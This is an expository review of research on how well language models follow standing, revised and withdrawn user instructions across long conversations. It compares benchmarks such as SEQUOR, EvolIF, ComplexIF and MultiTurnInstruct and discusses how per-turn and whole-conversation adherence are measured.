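Old replies can also make new answers worse. When summaries replaced the full replies, the median answer was about 25% shorter, and the researchers found that answers were often more focused. In one conversation, a user asked why a method for training neural networks divides by a certain term, and then whether this would slow down a network that was far from the right solution. With the full history, the model answered the second question in 11,153 characters and mostly repeated its answer to the first, while with summaries it addressed the new question in 3,754 characters. Models can also carry over errors from their own earlier replies, which is one proposed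 cause of declining adherence.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to decide, for each message, whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier replies. This kept over 99% of the performance of always including them while using 87% of the tokens. The small saving suggests that it is hard to predict which replies are safe to drop.

### Does the history hardly matter?

No model came close to its full-history performance when given no history, which rules out the claim that a chat model can do without the earlier conversation entirely. The table fits better with the weaker claim that the last exchange is usually enough.

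But the table provides little evidence about standing instructions, because two of the reduced histories, including the one with summaries, kept every user turn. They shortened the input by cutting the model's own replies, so a word limit from turn 1 was still there word for word. Only the other two versions could remove a standing instruction. When the model sees only the last exchange, an instruction from the first message is gone by round 3 unless someone has repeated it. Wang and colleagues saw the same loss when they kept only the most recent turns.

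The judge, GPT-5, was instructed to rate quality by how well each response addressed the user's current prompt, considering completeness, accuracy, clarity and helpfulness. To rate staying on topic, it looked for drift, tangents and repetition. These criteria cover relevance and part of coherence, but not whether a reply obeys the active instructions. The judge saw the whole conversation, so it could still take earlier requirements into account. It did so at least once, when it criticised a revised storage plan for ignoring the user's request to reserve two drives for backups. But it had no instruction to look for such failures, so it may have missed others.

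Even a judge that caught every violation might not have changed the overall result. Suppose one comparison in twelve involves a standing instruction, and each time the shortened history causes a violation, so the full-history reply wins. If the other comparisons split evenly, the two win rates differ by about 8 points, which Huang and colleagues would have counted as comparable. They didn't report how many of their conversations contained standing instructions, so the true share could be higher or lower.

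The label "self-contained" has a similar gap. The classification prompt defines a self-contained request as fully understandable without the earlier conversation, and asks GPT-5 to look for signs of dependence such as unclear pronouns or references to "the second one". "Suggest a quick dessert for six people" has no such signs, so it would count as self-contained even if the user had mentioned a nut allergy in turn 1. Judged on that message alone, an almond tart would be a good answer.

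A standing instruction is easy to lose when a later request makes sense on its own. If a user mentions an allergy and later asks for a dessert, the reply will look normal even if the allergy is missing from the model's input. If the user instead writes "make it shorter" and the previous answer is missing, the reply will probably be confused and the user will notice at once.

Almost all the questions in SEQUOR can be answered without the conversation history, because Canaverde and colleagues told the model that wrote them to make them independent of one another. The constraint from the first round still applies to every reply. Average accuracy with a single constraint fell by 26% between the first and last rounds.

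They also chose their constraints using something close to the removal check. Four small models answered 100 tasks without seeing the constraint, and three LLM judges checked whether the answers satisfied it. The researchers kept a constraint only if every judge found that at least 70% of the answers failed it. This removed rules such as "Answer in proper English", which models follow without being told. A model that saw only the current question should therefore satisfy the remaining constraints no more than about 30% of the time, assuming it behaves like the four small ones.

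Some evidence also suggests that earlier replies can help a model follow instructions. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gave models a fixed history written by GPT-5.5, then removed the substance of the assistant's replies while keeping the user's turns. On items testing easily overlooked constraints, this eliminated the benefit of the fixed history and often lowered scores, especially for mid-tier models. The paper explains that good replies had restated the constraints, which kept them prominent. The other two kinds of item did not show this pattern, so the result is compatible with what Huang and colleagues found in ordinary chats. Together, the two studies support trimming old replies in many conversations, but with more caution where a user has set conditions early on. They do not support discarding the user's own earlier messages.

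### An audit of sixteen benchmarks

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders grade 16 benchmarks on eight properties of interaction, including context retention and common ground. The coders worked from the benchmarks' papers and official documentation, and agreed on 120 of the 128 grades before settling the rest.

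A grade of 0 means that a benchmark doesn't measure the property, 1 means that it measures it partially or incidentally, and 2 means that it measures it explicitly. For context retention, a benchmark gets a 2 if the model must persistently track user constraints, earlier turns or a changing task. A multi-turn benchmark gets a 1 if success depends only weakly on earlier context. For common ground, a benchmark gets a 1 if the model must use information from earlier turns, and a 2 if the benchmark scores how the model establishes, maintains or repairs shared understanding.

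| Grade | Context retention | Common ground |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | MT-Bench, CURATe, τ-bench, Common Ground | Rifts, Common Ground |
| 1 | Chatbot Arena, WildBench, RewardBench | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, CURATe, τ-bench |
| 0 | The other 9 | The other 10 |

Only Common Ground, in which two partners solve a puzzle together, received a 2 for both retention and common ground. CURATe comes closest to the allergy example, since it tests whether an assistant remembers and uses safety-critical facts about a user. It received a 2 for retention but a 1 for common ground, because it doesn't score how the model and the user reach a shared understanding.

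The nine zeros for context retention shouldn't be read as nine failed multi-turn tests. The auditors chose influential benchmarks that people use to support claims about alignment, then added five broader ones. Several of these benchmarks, such as the exam-style MMLU-Pro, were never meant to test conversation. The sample also leaves out MultiChallenge, SEQUOR and MultiTurnInstruct, which were designed to make earlier turns matter.

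The grades are more informative about benchmarks that do use conversations. WildBench draws on more than a million real chat logs and includes some earlier turns, but it scores only the final response, against a checklist for each task. One coder gave it a 2 for context retention and the other a 1, and a senior adjudicator settled on 1. A benchmark can still depend strongly on earlier turns when it scores only the last reply. MultiChallenge does this with rubric questions that test requirements from those turns. A checklist tests this dependence if it includes something that a model could learn only from the history.

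MT-Bench's score of 2 for context retention is hard to reconcile with Han's result. A difference of 0.01 points between seeing and not seeing the first round fits the definition of a 1 much better, at least for GPT-3.5-turbo. The coders based their score on documentation stating that the benchmark is designed to test multi-turn conversation. The audit didn't involve running any models on the benchmarks, so they could grade only what the designers intended.

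## Standing instructions and how long models obey them

Evaluators can measure adherence directly by stating an instruction once, continuing the conversation, and checking every reply against the instructions in force. Plotting the success rate for each round shows whether the model still follows the instruction long after the user gave it. The earliest tests of this kind covered only a few rounds and used rules simple enough for a program to check.

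### From single replies to short conversations

IFEval (2023) tests single replies. Its prompts combine a writing request with requirements drawn from 25 types, such as a word count or a required keyword, and a short program checks whether the reply meets each one. The program gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *COMPLEXIF* that frontier models now score close to perfect on IFEval.

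Multi-IF (2024) extended IFEval's prompts to three rounds. Each round adds an instruction, and the earlier ones stay in force. It contains 4,501 conversations in eight languages, according to *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn research. All 14 models in the original test failed more often with each round, and *Hy-MultiTurn* cites a fall in accuracy from 87.7% to 70.7% for the best of them. But the third reply has to meet more requirements than the first, so accuracy would probably fall even if models never lost track of an instruction.

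SysBench (2025) applies the same idea to developers' instructions by testing whether a model keeps following its system prompt as the conversation goes on. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, describe both benchmarks as tests of whether a model follows all its instructions throughout a conversation.

People don't always follow every earlier instruction either. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), the user asks questions about images and scatters instructions across the conversation. Human raters who wrote reference answers followed an average of 94% of the instructions at each turn.

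### How SEQUOR's authors built 50-round conversations

Three rounds are too few to show whether a model still follows an instruction from round 1 in round 30. Canaverde and colleagues designed SEQUOR to test this, taking its constraints from a public collection of a million real conversations recorded in 2023. They had a language model extract every constraint that users had stated in English, then kept those about language, style, format and numbers. They left out rules about content, which were harder to extract and less likely to apply across topics, so SEQUOR doesn't include constraints such as avoiding nuts because of an allergy.

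After removing duplicates and offensive text, the researchers tried each constraint on 100 tasks at each of three stages, with three LLM judges.

| Filter | A constraint stays if | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Every judge finds that it suits at least 70% of the tasks | "Your answer must include a Python function definition." |
| Non-trivial | Every judge finds that at least 70% of answers written without it break it | "Answer in proper English." |
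| Objective | All the judges give the same verdict on at least 70% of the answers | "Write a creative response." |

SEQUOR's final pool has 1,446 constraints, such as avoiding the word "and", replying in Azerbaijani, and ending every answer with "Thank you for asking". Many users probably meant their rule for one answer only, as with "Summarize into a Facebook post." SEQUOR's templates turn each constraint into a standing instruction with wording such as "In every reply, abide by this rule". There is therefore no good reason to treat the rule as expired in later replies, although few real users are this explicit.

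With a 70% threshold, a constraint can pass the first filter and still be a poor fit for up to 30% of questions, so perfect accuracy may be out of reach. This should lower scores by a similar amount in every round, so it is unlikely to explain a decline.

Some conversations need several constraints at once, so the researchers also assembled 948 compatible sets of three. One set requires a single first-person paragraph in Hindi. They kept a set only if the judges found no conflict on at least 70% of tasks and at least one sampled answer met all three constraints on at least 70% of tasks.

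The benchmark has five regimes, which differ in when the user gives the constraints:

| Regime | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Single | Gives one constraint in round 1 |
| Tuples | Gives three constraints in round 1 |
| Replace | Gives one constraint in round 1 and swaps it for a new one every 5 or 10 rounds |
| Add | Gives one constraint in round 1 and adds another every 5 or 10 rounds, up to three |
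| Everything | Gives up to three constraints at random intervals of one to five rounds, which either join or replace the earlier ones |

Replace and Add each come in two versions, which makes seven sets of 200 conversations. The user asks the same questions in every set, so only the constraints differ. Per-turn accuracy counts a reply as correct only if it meets every constraint, so a reply that meets two of the three constraints in round 30 of an Add conversation is a failure.

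SEQUOR measures how long a model follows an instruction without a reminder. Its scripted user never complains, and just asks the next question even if the model has ignored the snarkiness rule for 40 rounds. Many real users would repeat the rule after the first polite answer.

### Accuracy over 50 rounds

Canaverde and colleagues tested 11 models. The table shows the average drop in per-turn accuracy between round 1 and round 50, in percentage points, and the drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which ranked best overall.

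| Regime | Average loss, all 11 models | Loss, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Tuples | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Replace, every 10 rounds | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| Add, every 10 rounds | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Everything | 27.2 | 9.0 |

The paper reports an average loss of 63 points across the Add regime. Even the best model ended below 60% accuracy in Tuples and Add.

Models vary widely around these averages. With a single constraint, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points and Gemma3-4B lost 54.5. Model size is a poor predictor of the loss, since GPT-oss-120B lost 35.5 points while the much smaller Qwen3-4B lost 12.5. A small loss doesn't necessarily mean good adherence, because a model that fails often in round 1 has less accuracy to lose.

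The large loss of accuracy in Add needs similar caution, because the task gets harder as the model goes from one constraint in round 1 to three in round 50. Comparing Add with Tuples in the same round is fairer once the user has added all the constraints, since both then have three. Average accuracy in Add fell below that in Tuples as soon as the user added the third constraint, in round 11 or 21 depending on the version. Three constraints given at different times therefore seem harder to follow than three given together, even though the model has had less time to lose track of the later ones.

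Replacement has the opposite effect, returning average accuracy to about its round 1 level each time the user cancelled the old constraint and gave a new one. This happened as late as round 41, so a long history doesn't by itself stop a model from following a new instruction. But accuracy then tended to fall faster than it had at the start, apparently because of the longer history. By round 50, nine rounds after the last replacement, the average was 22.7 points below round 1. In the Single regime, a slightly larger loss took 49 rounds.

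Some of the losses may have occurred simply because a conversation outgrew the model's context window and an instruction from round 1 dropped out of the input. GPT-oss-120B was particularly exposed because its Single conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, compared with 34,000 for Gemini. Most of the tested models have windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, and some conversations exhausted them, according to the paper. The Everything regime avoids this problem because the user states every active constraint within the previous 15 rounds. Average accuracy still fell by 27.2 points in that regime, so missing instructions can't explain the whole decline.

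Ten of the 11 models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and several were small. The other, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is a lightweight model, and none of the 11 was the strongest available at the time. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write answers for checking their judge, but did not test either on the benchmark. The average losses are therefore a poor estimate of how much frontier models would lose, and the best model's losses are probably a closer estimate.

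### Tests of stronger models

Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, tested GPT-5 and nine other models on EvolIF, a benchmark whose conversations have no fixed length. A program decides when the user changes topic, returns to an old one, or adds, alters or drops a constraint, and a language model puts each decision into words. Code checks nine of the twelve constraint groups, and an LLM judge checks the other three. The conversation ends when the model fails three rounds in a row, which represents a user running out of patience.

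GPT-5 lasted 19.3 rounds on average and met every constraint in 14.1 of them, or 73%. Its longest run without a failure averaged 8.8 rounds. Gemini 3.0 Pro came second with 16.4 rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick lasted only 8.1. The number of ongoing conversations fell most steeply at rounds 4 to 5 and 11 to 12. Jia and colleagues interpret these as points where models can no longer track the accumulated instructions. The earlier drop also has a simpler explanation, which is that no conversation can end before a model has failed three times.

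Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on ComplexIF, which uses fixed transcripts and scores only the last reply. Because this doesn't track compliance from round to round within a conversation, they compared conversations of different lengths. One part of the benchmark has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three format constraints and four to ten rounds, and a program checks the result. The user states the first constraint in the opening message and any others later. The other part has 1,471 tasks with rubric questions about matters such as tone or persona, and some of these have only one round.

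To check that each task was possible, the researchers had GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 write up to eight final replies. They discarded the task if no reply met every constraint, so a task could stay in the benchmark after seven failures and one success.

| Model | Format tasks passed | Rubric tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 76.5% |
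| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 71.5% |
| Average of all 14 models | 25.1% | 64.5% |

The low scores on format tasks are largely due to the constraints themselves. In one task, the user asks for a poem and says in the third message that each sentence must begin with the last word of the previous one. The fourth message asks for a revision without repeating the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rule at two of the three transitions between sentences, but at the other it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The reply therefore failed, although the rule was clearly still affecting the model's output.

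Conversation length had no detectable effect on the share of tasks that models solved, which changed by +0.53 percentage points per extra round (standard error 0.46). Models also met constraints from the opening message about as often as those stated just before the final reply. The number of constraints mattered much more. On average, models passed 33.4% of format tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three.

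This partly conflicts with SEQUOR, where accuracy in the Replace regime fell well before the tenth round. The formats may explain the difference. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier replies, and in the poem task they all obey the rules, so the tested model has good examples to continue from. In SEQUOR, the tested model continues from its own earlier replies, including any that broke the rule. The constraints also differ, and if models usually break a rule in round 4, accuracy can't fall much further by round 10. Xu and colleagues note that results may differ in much longer conversations.

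*Hy-MultiTurn*, from July 2026, covers longer conversations and newer models. Its dialogues are in Chinese and run for 12 to 76 turns. It also scores only the last reply. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 41.1% of its replies, Grok 4.5 in 39.9%, Kimi K3 in 35.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 30.4%.

The benchmark also gives partial credit, which helps show where models struggle. On tasks with dozens of accumulated and revised rules, GPT-5.5 earned 86.2% of the available credit. On tasks that depend on something the user mentioned early and in passing, such as owning a cat, it earned 71.2%, and Grok 4.5 earned only 48.9%. Explicit rules therefore seem easier for these models than constraints they have to infer, although the two groups differ in other ways. The researchers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary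 use.

### Success in a round and success in a conversation

Per-turn accuracy doesn't tell a user how likely a conversation is to go by without a single violation. Let A_{d,k} be 1 if the reply in round *k* of conversation *d* meets every active constraint, and 0 otherwise. For *D* conversations of *K* rounds,

per-turn accuracy in round *k* = (A_{1,k} + A_{2,k} + … + A_{D,k}) / D

whole-conversation success = the share of conversations *d* in which A_{d,1} × A_{d,2} × … × A_{d,K} = 1

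Suppose a model meets each constraint in 98% of rounds, and that every failure is independent of the others. With one constraint, the chance of getting through 50 rounds without a violation is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

With three constraints, the model has 150 chances to fail, and the result is

0.98^150 ≈ 0.05

With three constraints, the model would still have a per-turn accuracy of 0.98^3, or about 94%, but only about a 5% chance of completing 50 rounds without a violation. To complete 50 rounds without a violation half the time, it would need to meet a single constraint in 98.6% of rounds, or each of three constraints in 99.5%. A model that matched the 94% human raters achieved in *MMMT-IF* would follow a single instruction through all 50 rounds only about 5% of the time.

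These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. One SEQUOR set has 200 conversations of 50 rounds each. If exactly four replies failed in every round, per-turn accuracy would be 98% throughout, but the failures could be concentrated in a few conversations or spread across many.

| Where the failures fall | Conversations with no violation |
|---|---|
| The same four conversations fail in every round | 196 of 200 (98%) |
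| The failures are spread at random | About 73 of 200 (36%) |
| Each conversation fails exactly once | 0 of 200 |

A curve of per-turn accuracy therefore sets only an upper limit on whole-conversation success, which can't exceed the accuracy in the worst round. In SEQUOR, the models' accuracy with one constraint fell by an average of 26.1 points by round 50, so on average at most 73.9% of their conversations can have been free of violations. The limit is 34.6% when the user adds a constraint every 10 rounds. The true shares could be much lower, but they can't be calculated from the published curves.

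The better measure depends on the instruction. A user who wants answers under 60 words will probably tolerate one long answer in 50, so per-turn accuracy is informative. If the instruction is never to delete an email without approval, one violation may do the damage, so whole-conversation success is the better measure.

Whole-conversation scoring also needs a much more accurate judge than per-turn scoring does. A judge that wrongly fails 2% of good replies at random would reduce a perfect model's success over 50 rounds to 36%. In a validation test, SEQUOR's judge wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant answers. That 11.5% error rate would still leave a perfect model with a per-turn accuracy of 88.5%.

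### Why failures are not independent

In a long conversation, the same constraint applies repeatedly. A model that can't write without pronouns will fail in nearly every round of a conversation that bans them, but may never fail in one that requires replies in Russian. Because failures cluster in some conversations, the model completes more conversations without a failure than a calculation that treats rounds as independent would predict.

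The EvolIF results suggest that failures do cluster. If a model fails each round independently with probability *f*, the expected number of rounds until it has failed three times in a row is

(1/f^3 − 1) / (1 − f)

GPT-5 failed 27.1% of its rounds. If those failures were independent, its conversations would last about 68 rounds on average before three failures in a row ended them. They actually lasted 19.3 rounds on average, so three failures in a row were far more common than this predicts.

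This clustering could arise because some conversations have harder constraints than others, because later rounds often have more constraints, or because a failed reply stays in the history and may make the next failure more likely. Jia and colleagues' figures can't separate these causes. They report that GPT-5 succeeded in only 29% of the rounds that followed a failure, compared with 73% of rounds overall, but the stopping rule exaggerates the difference. Every conversation ends with three failures in a row, so each one includes at least two failures to recover.

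Constraints within a single reply also affect each other. Xu and colleagues multiplied success rates for single constraints to predict how often a model would meet two or three together. Every model did better than predicted, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. They attribute this to shared difficulty, meaning that some tasks make every constraint hard to meet and others make them all easy. In their analysis of 1,168 format tasks, all 14 models failed 421 and all 14 solved 46.

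Constraints can also interfere with each other, so a model follows all of them less often than its success rates on each one alone would predict. Harada and colleagues studied this with single prompts containing up to ten instructions. When they measured each instruction alone and multiplied the success rates, their predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points for five writing instructions and 34 points for ten. The errors fell to 4 and 2 points when they multiplied rates measured with the other instructions present. In a related coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 2%.

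A developer who has tested each rule separately therefore can't safely multiply the success rates to predict how often a single reply will follow every rule. Predicting this for a whole conversation is harder still, because the rates can also change from round to round. It is more reliable to run complete conversations with all the rules in place and count how many contain no violations.

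## Instructions that are replaced, added to or in conflict

To count violations, a tester needs a correct list of the instructions in force in each round, because errors in the list will make good replies fail and bad ones pass. The list is easy to write when a user states one rule and never changes it, but users also add conditions, loosen limits, drop rules and later bring them back.

### Keeping the list up to date

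As before, I_k is the set of constraints on the reply in round *k*. A user's message can change the set in four ways:

add *c*: I_k = I_{k−1} + *c*

replace *c* with *d*: I_k = I_{k−1} − *c* + *d*

cancel *c*: I_k = I_{k−1} − *c*

restore *c*: I_k = I_{k−1} + *c* − *d*, where *d* is the constraint that replaced *c*, if there is one

Here "+" adds a constraint to the set and "−" removes one. If a message does neither, the set stays the same. The tester also has to keep a record of old constraints, because a user who asks to go back to short answers may not repeat the limit.

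The dinner conversation might continue like this:

| Round | What the user does | Change | Active constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a week of dinners, mentions the allergy, sets a 60-word limit | Add two | Under 60 words, no nuts |
| 2 | Asks for a dessert for Saturday | None | Under 60 words, no nuts |
| 3 | Asks for all quantities in grams from now on | Add | Under 60 words, no nuts, grams |
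| 4 | Raises the limit to 100 words | Replace | Under 100 words, no nuts, grams |
| 5 | Says the grams no longer matter | Cancel | Under 100 words, no nuts |
| 6 | Asks to go back to the first word limit | Restore | Under 60 words, no nuts |

The ban on nuts applies throughout the conversation because it depends on a fact about the user, their allergy. Only a correction to that fact could remove the ban, such as a test showing that the user isn't allergic.

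Some of these changes are hard to detect in a model's replies. A 45-word answer in round 4 satisfies both the old limit and the new one, so it doesn't show whether the model has taken the change into account. An 80-word answer in round 6 is more revealing because it fits the limit the user just withdrew but breaks the current one. Cancellations are the hardest to detect. After round 5 the user no longer requires grams but hasn't banned them, so a model that keeps using them still gets a full score for adherence.

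### "Make this one longer"

Suppose the user now asks for a sorbet recipe, gets one in 50 words, and replies, "Make this one longer." The 60-word limit clearly doesn't apply to the next reply, but it is less clear whether it applies again when the user then asks which wine to serve.

The user may have made an exception for one recipe, in which case the word limit applies again to the question about wine. Or the user may have found the limit too tight and dropped it altogether. A 90-word answer about wine fails on the first reading and passes on the second. The words "this one" suggest an exception, but that reading would be less convincing if the user asked for a longer version three times in a row, even if no single message cancelled the limit.

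The update rule can't settle this, because it applies only after someone has decided what kind of change the message makes. A tester can avoid the problem by having the user say "for this recipe only" or by leaving the next reply unscored. Both options make the scores easier to interpret, but they remove a difficulty that models face with real users.

*PairPref* (2026) directly tests exceptions to lasting preferences. Each pair of items places the same preference and request in two situations. The preference should guide the answer in one, but in the other the model should set it aside even though it remains valid. The candidate replies include one that departs from the preference with an acknowledgement and another that departs from it without one. This distinction is also useful for the sorbet recipe, because if the model introduces the long version as an exception, the user can see how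 it interpreted the request and correct it if necessary.

### Slots and values in older dialogue systems

Researchers worked on a narrower form of this record-keeping, called *dialogue state tracking*, long before today's chat models. The task is to record what a user currently wants from a system that, for example, books restaurants and trains. The record is a list of *slots*, such as area or price range, each with a value. MultiWOZ, a widely used dataset from 2018, contains such conversations labeled with the correct values.

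The usual score is *joint goal accuracy*:

joint goal accuracy = user turns after which every slot in the predicted record is correct / all user turns

A user might ask for a cheap restaurant in the centre, then add that the food should be Italian, then change the area to the north of the city.

| User turn | Correct record | Predicted record | All correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap, centre | cheap, centre | Yes |
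| 2 | cheap, centre, Italian | cheap, centre, Italian | Yes |
| 3 | cheap, north, Italian | cheap, centre, Italian | No |

Joint goal accuracy is 2/3, or 67%, although seven of the eight predicted values are correct. If the system never corrects the area, every later turn will also count as wrong. Per-turn accuracy is also all-or-nothing, but it measures whether the reply follows the record, while joint goal accuracy measures whether the record is correct.

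*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) describes classic state tracking as predicting values for a fixed list of slots. This works when designers can list in advance everything a user might specify. A restaurant system has no slot for a snarky tone or for ending every answer with "Thank you for asking". Designers could add a slot for each, but users would keep inventing new rules. A slot and its value also don't show whether a rule covers one reply or all of them, or applies only under some condition, such as when the user is cooking for guests.

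### Several topics, each with its own rules

The dinner conversation has a single list of active instructions, but a user working on several tasks may have one for each. In EvolIF, Jia and colleagues track the topics so far, the instruction attached to each topic, and the individual constraints within each instruction. In one example, a user asks for a book-review rubric that starts with a quotation, then adds that it must have three bullet points. The user moves on to a video game and asks for Markdown, then returns to the rubric and changes three bullet points to five. At that point the quotation rule applies again, although the user hasn't repeated it, and the Markdown rule does not.

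Jia and colleagues also made replacements detectable. They sorted constraints into 12 groups so that no reply can satisfy two constraints from the same group, and allowed each topic at most one constraint per group. A model that keeps to three bullet points after the user changes the number to five will therefore fail.

An EvolIF conversation ends when the simulated user runs out of patience, which by default happens after three failed rounds in a row. The researchers base this on flow theory, a psychological account of how people become absorbed in an activity. According to the theory, absorption survives small disruptions but not prolonged failure. The researchers found no agreed figure for how many failures real users tolerate and chose three as a practical default.

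The patience setting affects how far apart the models seem. One of the endurance scores adds up the share of constraints that a model met in each round. GPT-5 scored 17.1 with the default patience, but only 7.0 when the first failure ended the conversation. Llama 4 Maverick scored 5.2 and 2.0 respectively, so GPT-5's lead was more than twice as large with the default patience.

The score also depends on how results are averaged. GPT-5 met 88.6% of individual constraints and met every constraint in 72.9% of its rounds. Its *stability*, the average of each conversation's success rate, was 66.4%. Stability is lower because conversations that go badly end early and contribute few rounds to the pooled figure. For example, a model that succeeds in 16 of 20 rounds in one conversation and 1 of 4 in another has succeeded in 71% of all rounds, but its stability is 53%.

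EvolIF's 150 conversations mix additions, alterations and removals, so these figures can't show which kind of change is hardest. In SEQUOR, added constraints lowered accuracy sharply and replacements temporarily restored it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested the kinds of change separately. They wrote earlier messages leading up to tasks with known answers, so they could score the last reply with the original answer key. On school maths problems, GPT-5.5 was right 99.0% of the time when it received the whole problem in one message, 97.0% when the user revised details twice, and 87.5% when the user switched tasks twice.

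Switching tasks is probably harder because the model has to drop some information and keep the rest. If the user moves from planning dinners to writing a shopping list, the allergy still matters but the request for seven dishes doesn't. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time in conversations with two revisions and 82% in those with two switches.

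Even an accurate list doesn't fully solve the problem. On database queries with task switches, restating the user's complete current request in every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved from a single message.

### When the newest instruction shouldn't win

Under the update rule, a later instruction overrides an earlier one, which isn't always what people want. If someone with authority over an office's heating sets it to 20 degrees and a visitor then asks for 24, the assistant should refuse the visitor's request even though it is newer.

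Han included this situation as one of the nine tasks in the MultiTurnInstruct benchmark. The model receives a stream of commands with different levels of importance and should carry out each one only if it doesn't conflict with a more important command. In another task, the user asks the model to keep something secret, such as a phone number, and later asks for an email that would naturally include it. Both instructions are still active, so a good reply writes the email and leaves out the number. Han groups these two tasks with the dietary recommendations as tests of conflict resolution. The other six tasks cover simpler retrieval and tracking, including one in which the user keeps changing the criteria for choosing a product.

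GPT-4o was the best of the tested models on six of the nine tasks, but its scores on five of the nine declined as the number of earlier rounds grew. It was good at reciting instructions. When asked to repeat a particular earlier instruction, such as the third, it averaged 0.821 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences and gives a perfect match a score of 1, and 61% of its recitations were perfect. Han reports weaker results when instructions conflicted, and reports that models' scores on the conflict tasks were relatively weakly related to their scores on the other tasks.

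Han concludes that models can retrieve the instructions but have trouble tracking and following them. The results fit that conclusion but don't quite prove it. A model asked for the third instruction is told what to look for, whereas a model writing an email has to recognize unprompted that an earlier request for secrecy applies. BLEU also gives partial credit for a slightly wrong recitation, while most of the other tasks require an exact match, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

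### Cancelled rules that persist

Varshney and Yadav's work, from October 2026, addresses the blind spot around cancellation. They score each reply in two ways:

persistence = active constraints that the reply meets / all active constraints

relapse = withdrawn constraints that the reply still meets / all withdrawn constraints

A reply can satisfy a withdrawn rule by accident. For instance, about 94% of ordinary answers avoid a given forbidden word, so avoiding it after the user lifts the ban is weak evidence that the model is still following the ban. Varshney and Yadav therefore count relapse only for types of constraint that a model meets by chance at most 10% of the time. They also ignore an old constraint that the new one implies, such as a 100-word limit that the user has cut to 60.

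In 240 scripted conversations of four to eight rounds, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, met 88.7% of active constraints in the first round and 65.3% in the eighth. Its relapse rate was 11%. Asking the model to write out the current rules before each answer lowered persistence from 79% to 59%, and the list it wrote was right only 0.3% of the time.

The researchers then trained the model in three stages. They first taught it to summarise a conversation as a list of active and withdrawn rules, and to answer from such a list. Next, the model wrote lists and replies for new conversations. Programs checked them, and the researchers trained the model further on the rounds in which the list was exactly right and the reply met every active rule and followed no withdrawn one. In the last stage, they trained it on 931 pairs of its own replies. The better reply in each pair passed every check.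 The worse one followed a withdrawn rule in about 70% of the pairs and broke an active rule in the rest. Neither people nor an LLM judge had to label anything.

The table shows results for 300 new conversations, some with types of constraint absent from training. A conversation counts as a success only if the model meets every active constraint and never relapses.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Persistence | Relapse | Successful conversations |
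|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| After the second stage | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| After the third stage | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
| Before training, with a correct list of active rules in every round | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |

In the second row, the model became better at following active rules but also almost twice as likely to follow withdrawn ones. Errors in the model's list of rules don't explain this. On a separate set with only familiar types of constraint, the list was exactly right 92% of the time, yet relapse still rose from 11% to 26%. The first two stages apparently taught the model to follow rules in general, including those it had correctly listed as withdrawn. It needed examples that treated relapse as a mistake before it learned to stop.

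But the method lowered accuracy on IFEval's single prompts from 72.5% to 66.0%, and accuracy in the third round of Multi-IF, where users only add constraints, from 40.0% to 33.6%. It also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, raising the share of successful conversations from 16.3% to 35.7%. Varshney and Yadav didn't try larger models, and they note that stronger ones may rarely relapse.

### The effect of mentioning an inactive instruction

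Varshney and Yadav also gave the untrained model a list that named the withdrawn rules under a heading telling it not to follow them. Relapse rose to 38.0%, compared with 14.8% when the list contained only active rules. *When Context Changes* (2026) describes a similar effect. In one example, a user changes a preference from visual learning to reading, and a later message describes "visual" as an earlier choice that is no longer current. Moving such reminders closer to the final question raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either position, so this effect may be limited to weaker models.

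Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested newer models on a subtler case, in which the user considers a change and then rejects it. In one example, a user who is buying four bags asks about buying two instead. The correct total is $150 if the user accepts the change, but stays at $300 if the user rejects it. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks in maths, coding, database queries and calls to software tools.

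| What the user does partway through | Average accuracy of eight models |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 55.4% |
| Clarifies a requirement twice | 51.0% |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| Proposes the same change and rejects it | 47.4% |

All four figures are low partly because the user reveals each task in pieces. The rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. A simple clarification, which proposes nothing, lowered it by 4.4, leaving 3.6 points attributable to the proposal and its rejection. Repeating the interruption widened the gap between the two. In tests of four models, four rounds of clarification lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and four rejected proposals lowered it by 20.8.

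Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had solved without an interruption but failed after a rejected proposal. In 59.6% of these failures, the final reply contained the rejected content. This suggests a cause they call "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, in which a model treats something the user mentioned as though it were in force.

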